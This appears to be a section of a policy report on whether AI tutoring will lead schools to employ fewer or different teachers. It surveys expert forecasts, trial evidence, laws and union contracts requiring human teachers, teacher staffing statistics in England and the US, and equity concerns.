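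## Whether schools would employ fewer teachers or different ones

AI can cut what a school spends on teaching only if the school employs fewer or lower-paid adults. *AI Won't Replace Teachers—But Teachers Who Use AI Will Change Teaching* (Guerra-López, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly a third of experts thought AI could put teaching jobs at risk within two decades. Others expect schools to keep their teachers, or to keep the adults but change what they do.

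### Three predictions

Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, expects computers to do most teaching within a few decades. He argues that one teacher with 30 pupils cannot give each of them individual attention, while a computer can track exactly what each pupil is good and bad at (Ivanova, 2025, *Duolingo CEO says AI is a better teacher than humans*). He expects schools to survive, with adults looking after the children, because "you still need childcare". He thinks quizzes and drills suit some subjects better than others, and that schools will change slowly.

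In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could instead make good teachers more valuable. They imagine a tool that uses weekly quizzes and classroom observation to identify what each pupil finds hard. It suggests how to group the class and what to teach each group, and the teacher decides whether to follow the advice. Small groups work better with more adults, so schools that used the tool might hire more teachers. The economists do not expect this to happen by itself, because they think developers are too interested in replacing workers.

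They also argue that AI should work better as an adviser than alone, because unsupervised software has to be nearly flawless, while an adviser can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, since an expert checks its suggestions. This argument is weaker than it sounds for tutoring, because Google's model made hardly any factual errors in the first British trial and models have improved since. So far, pupils ignoring AI tutors has been a bigger problem than the tutors' mistakes.

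In *AI Won't Replace Great Teachers*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and Gardner (2026) also expect good teachers to matter more, because AI will take over much of their administrative work. They cite company figures of 7 to 10 hours saved per week, around ten times the saving in the randomized trial of the lesson planner Aila.

MacKenzie Price, the co-founder of Alpha School, expects schools to keep adults as guides, as Alpha does, while software teaches the academic subjects. Price writes in *The Future of School Is More Human, Not Less* that teachers will never be replaced, but also that future classrooms will not have "teachers" in the traditional sense. Both statements can be true only if a guide counts as a teacher. The difference matters to someone trained to teach chemistry, because a guide would not teach it.

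None of these people gives a full forecast for staffing. The table fills the gaps with what their arguments imply.

| | Pupils per adult | Pay | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Ahn: software teaches and adults look after children | More, or the same number with less specialized adults | Lower | Childcare and supervision |
| Acemoglu and colleagues: AI advises teachers | The same or fewer | Higher, if teaching skill stays scarce | Subject knowledge, plus judging the AI's advice |
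| Price: software teaches and adults motivate | About 5 at Alpha, more in a cheaper version | $60,000 to $150,000 at Alpha | Coaching and motivation |

The economist Joshua Gans argues that expertise is valuable partly because few people have it, according to a summary by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank (AEI 2026). If AI helps a new teacher do as well as an experienced one, pupils benefit, but schools have less reason to pay extra for experience. Tutor CoPilot closed a similar gap in performance, bringing pupils of the lowest-rated tutors up to the level of pupils of the best. Better teaching therefore need not bring teachers higher pay, although any effect on pay would be slow because most public schools use fixed scales.

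### Supervision, order, motivation and grades

The trials give von Ahn some support on instruction, though instruction is only part of what schools do. In StudentBench, AI tutors did nearly as well as human tutors in an hour of tutoring. In the four mathematics studies where AI replaced a teacher, students did about as well with either, though the estimate was very uncertain.

Schools also look after children while their parents work. Software cannot do this, so a school needs an adult for every group of young children even if a computer does all the teaching. Any saving has to come from paying that adult less or making the group larger. Suppose a teacher costs $100,000 a year and has 20 pupils, or $5,000 per pupil. A supervisor who costs $50,000 would halve the cost per pupil with a group of 20 but save nothing with a group of 10.

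It is unclear how many pupils such a supervisor could manage. The Tennessee groups each had four to eight pupils and a teacher or specialist. The Nigerian sessions had about 30 pupils at a time, but the pupils had volunteered and the adult was a trained teacher. Keeping 20 bored teenagers at work is a large part of what teachers learn to do, so someone who can do it may cost more than half as much as a teacher.

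Motivation is the weakest point in von Ahn's case. He says Duolingo has run about 16,000 experiments on its users and learned, for instance, when to send each of them a reminder. But Duolingo's users chose to learn a language, and those who lose interest can leave. The typical pupil in Tennessee had to attend and still didn't use the AI tutor after most mistakes. Researchers at Stanford, quoted by LA School Report, say that the tutoring programmes known to work depend on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged".

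Children may need adults to push them to use software partly because the software is dull. In an interview with Education Week (2026), Dan Meyer argues that children seem disengaged at computers because adults have programmed the computers to do boring things. He would have pupils make sketches and graphs and share them with each other instead of submitting answers to a machine. If he is right, children would need less pushing to use better software, but his approach also requires a class of other children and probably someone to run the discussion.

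Finally, schools certify what pupils know. AI has made this harder, because a pupil can now hand in excellent homework without understanding it. In the Chinese county, homework marks rose while exam marks fell. A school that wants its grades to reflect what pupils understand will have to watch them do more of their work, which takes adult time.

Von Ahn is probably right that software can take over much of the explanation and practice. He is less convincing when he treats the rest of the job as childcare, because the adult in the room seems to determine how much pupils use the software. That fits Price's division of labour better, but Alpha has not shown that this division works with ordinary pupils or with 20 of them per guide. The Tutor CoPilot trial supports Acemoglu and colleagues, but in the Turkish trial, students of weaker teachers did worse when their teachers had an AI assistant,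 so a tool for teachers can also make teaching worse.

### Laws that require a human teacher

California has gone furthest in requiring by law that teachers be human. Assembly Bill 2148, which the governor signed on 30 June 2026, requires any public school employee, or contractor working in a public school, to be a "natural person". It passed 76 to 0 in one chamber and 37 to 0 in the other, according to CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

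An earlier version would also have stopped schools from punishing staff who refused to use educational technology, or from disciplining them on the basis of information produced by AI. Local News Matters (2026) reports that legislators dropped these parts because of concerns about how they would work in practice. The law determines who can hold a teaching post, but it does not set how many posts a school must have. A district could assign 60 pupils to one human teacher and supplement the teaching with tutoring software without breaking this particular rule.

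An Illinois law signed in August 2025 bars community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in a course. Teachers may still use AI tools, and one opponent in the legislature called the law too vague to work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*. California requires human instructors at its community colleges and, under a newer law, at California State University, according to the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*.

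More states may restrict the use of AI in place of teachers. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in classrooms across 27 states by June. It lists a South Carolina bill that would prohibit AI from replacing licensed teachers in core instruction or grading. A New Jersey bill would require public school employees to be human (News 12 New Jersey, *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms*, 2026). In New York, a small district's plan to use a humanoid robot in science and technology classes led to two bills against robot teachers (Post Journal, *Bans on robot teachers introduced*, 2026). One of them expressly allows other technology that supports teachers, so it would not affect an AI tutor on a laptop.

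Older rules probably protect more jobs than these new ones, because they limit the number of pupils per teacher. Florida's constitution caps core classes at 18 pupils up to third grade, 22 in grades 4 to 8 and 25 in high school. A Florida high school could therefore cut a teacher by going from 20 pupils per class to 25, as in the earlier example, but a middle school could not. In England, classes for children aged 5 to 7 can have at most 30 pupils per teacher. Most American states also require public school teachers to hold a licence, while private schools such as Alpha can usually hire anyone they like. A public school that wanted to replace licensed teachers with guides would often need an exemption.

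### Contracts and parents

Union contracts can protect existing staff more directly. An American Federation of Teachers toolkit, updated in May, lists recent examples from colleges and universities (AFT, 2026). Eastern Illinois University has agreed not to lay off union-represented staff, or reduce their appointments, "as a direct result" of using generative AI. This is stronger than a rule that teachers must be human, but a university could still cut posts while buying AI and say it is short of money, or not replace people who retire. The City University of New York's contract limits the second option by requiring every course to have an instructor from its teaching staff.

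Unions elsewhere are asking for similar terms. *Professor Claude?* (Franklin, 2026) reports that university unions in Pennsylvania want their new contracts to protect them from AI teachers and evaluators. The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which has 117,000 members, wants AI kept out of public education until people understand its risks, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) includes sample contract language for its branches. The American Federation of Teachers, to which the Massachusetts union does not belong, has been more willing to make agreements with AI companies. In November 2026, it and its New York City affiliate signed a legally binding agreement with Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency in schools (AFT, 2026).

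Parents can also make it hard to replace a teacher, even if only some object. Under rules that Florida adopted in September 2026, pupils may use AI teaching tools directly only if their parents opt in (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). Oklahoma lets parents opt out. If the parents of 5 pupils in a class of 25 refuse, the school still needs someone to teach those 5, and that person could also teach the other 20.

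Parents disagree about the use of AI in schooling. Some in New Mexico objected to how long the reading tutor Amira kept recordings of their children's voices, and in response the Las Cruces district said it would stop using Amira for tutoring. The U.S. Department of Education encourages schools to use AI but has also published an argument that parents should be able to choose schooling without it. Other parents pay Alpha tens of thousands of dollars for two hours a day of software.

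### What has happened to teacher numbers

Schools in England do not have more pupils per teacher than before, which they would if AI were replacing teachers. State schools had 466,300 teachers in 2025–26, about 1,900 (0.4%) fewer than the year before, but the number of pupils fell by 112,200 (1.2%), according to School Vacancies' *DfE maintains it is on course to meet pledge*. The Department for Education's *School workforce in England* shows slightly fewer pupils per teacher in primary schools (20.7) and no change in secondary schools (16.7).

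The losses came mainly where there were fewer children, a pattern for which AI is a poor explanation. According to figures carried by Newswav, nursery and primary schools lost 2,857 teachers and secondary schools lost 457, while special schools, which teach children with disabilities and other additional needs, gained 1,127.

The number of teaching assistants in England rose by 6,200 to 295,200. This shift towards less specialized adults fits von Ahn's argument, but it started long before AI tutors. Schools have added 73,200 assistants since 2011, and growing provision for special needs is a more likely reason.

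Vacancies have also fallen since their peak in November 2023. This may be because more teachers are staying, rather than because AI has reduced the number schools need. The share leaving fell from 9.0% to 8.5% in a year, which kept about 2,100 people in the profession, according to NFER's *Headlines of more teachers masks a more mixed picture on teacher shortages*. AI might have helped to keep some of them by reducing their workload, but nobody has shown that it did.

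American schools have moved even further from what we would expect if AI were replacing teachers. *Fewer students, more teachers* (Morton, 2026) reports that a quarter of public schools have lost at least 15% of their pupils since 2019, yet the number of teachers has grown. Federal pandemic aid paid for some of the extra staff until it ended in 2024.

Staff cuts now look likely for reasons unrelated to AI. Annual births in the United States are 16% below their 2007 peak, according to *Public schools are failing to prepare for fewer kids* (Fox, 2026). *What's Driving K-12 Enrollment Declines?* (Stone, 2026) reports that official projections put public school enrolment at 46.9 million in 2031, and that lower immigration is also reducing it. New York City's schools lost 23,000 pupils this autumn, almost 3% of the total, and officials are debating closures and whether to keep protecting the budgets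 of shrinking schools, according to *NYC schools shed 23,000 students* (Chalkbeat, 2026). The Hoover Institution's *Empty Desks* also attributes current talk of staff cuts to lost enrolment and other effects of the pandemic.

If districts cut teachers while buying AI tutors, the cuts may have other causes, though many people will blame the AI. Suppose a district with 10,000 pupils and 500 teachers loses 300 pupils and cuts 25 teachers. At 20 pupils per teacher, the lost pupils account for 15 of the cuts. AI might explain the other 10, but the end of federal aid or rising pension costs might equally explain them. To attribute those 10 cuts to AI, researchers would need to show that districts that used more of it cut more posts than similar districts with the same budget problems.

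Any effect may also be too recent to see. England counts its teachers in November and publishes the results the following summer, so the latest figures describe schools as they were a year ago. Schools plan staffing a year at a time and seldom dismiss teachers when they can reduce staff through retirements instead.

### Private tutors and homework help

Class-size limits don't protect private tutors, and few tutors have a union, so AI could affect their jobs sooner than those of schoolteachers. There are no good figures on the number of private tutors. Many teach a few hours a week alongside another job, and a tutor who loses two clients does not appear in any count of redundancies.

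Companies that sell educational help online have already made cuts. Chegg, an American company that mostly sold homework answers, said in October 2025 that it would cut 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a loss of visitors from Google. Duolingo announced in 2025 that it would replace contract workers with AI. But chatbots provide answers for free, and Duolingo's contractors were not tutors, so these cuts are weak evidence of what will happen to tutors who see a child every week and notice when the homework is not done. The end of federal aid also reduced American schools' spending on tutoring, so even a clear fall in tutors' work would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

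### Who gets a human teacher

Supporters hope AI tutors will narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils. In *AI Tutors* (Bailey and Warner, 2024), a debate about Sal Khan's book on AI in education, John Bailey argues that books and the internet gave people information, whereas AI gives them access to expertise. Rich families have always been able to buy expertise by hiring a tutor. For most poor pupils, the realistic alternative to an AI tutor is no tutor. England's national subsidy for school tutoring ended in 2024, more than a year before the government announced its plan for AI tutors, so few children would lose a human tutor because of the plan.

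The opposite fear is that poor pupils will be taught by software while rich pupils keep human teachers. Korchevskyi (2026), in *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, argues that AI is rapidly getting cheaper while teachers stay scarce and expensive, so a government short of money will be tempted to give poor children AI instead of teachers. Korchevskyi founded a network of schools and so has an interest in human teaching, but the argument follows directly from cost disease. He also points out that commenters told the U.S. Department of Education that AI would reduce children's time with teachers. The Department agreed that the human element mattered but left its grant priority for AI unchanged.

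Alpha shows how this could happen. Alpha, whose pupils are rich, has about four times as many adults per pupil as Unbound Academy, its free online counterpart. The two use similar software, and Alpha's fees mainly pay for staff.

Korchevskyi cites a Pew Research Center survey in which one in five American teenagers in families earning under $30,000 a year said they do all or almost all of their homework with chatbots, compared with 7% in families earning $75,000 or more. This could support either side, because the figure doesn't show how the teenagers use the chatbots. Some may have nobody at home who can explain algebra and may be getting help for the first time. Others may be copying answers, in which case the Chinese results suggest that they will fall further behind.

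The trials are more informative and give some reason for concern. Pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone learned more with AI on average, but those who were already ahead gained most. Among the American children left to use a reading tutor alone, high achievers were more likely to log on. An AI tutor can therefore be better than nothing for poor pupils and still widen the gap within a class. Supervision might narrow that gap, since the pupils in Tennessee, who all started below grade level, made gains in sessions with an adult present.

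There is no sign yet that poor pupils are losing their teachers to software. National figures would not show it if it began in a few places, most likely in schools that already struggle to recruit. Korchevskyi cites a count of 56,000 unfilled teaching posts in the United States. A school that advertises for a physics teacher for two years and then buys a software course has not dismissed anyone. Its pupils may be better off than they were with a string of substitutes, but the school now has less reason to keep advertising. Comparing how long teaching posts stay open in rich and poor districts, with and without AI tutors, would test Korchevskyi's fear better than counting layoffs.
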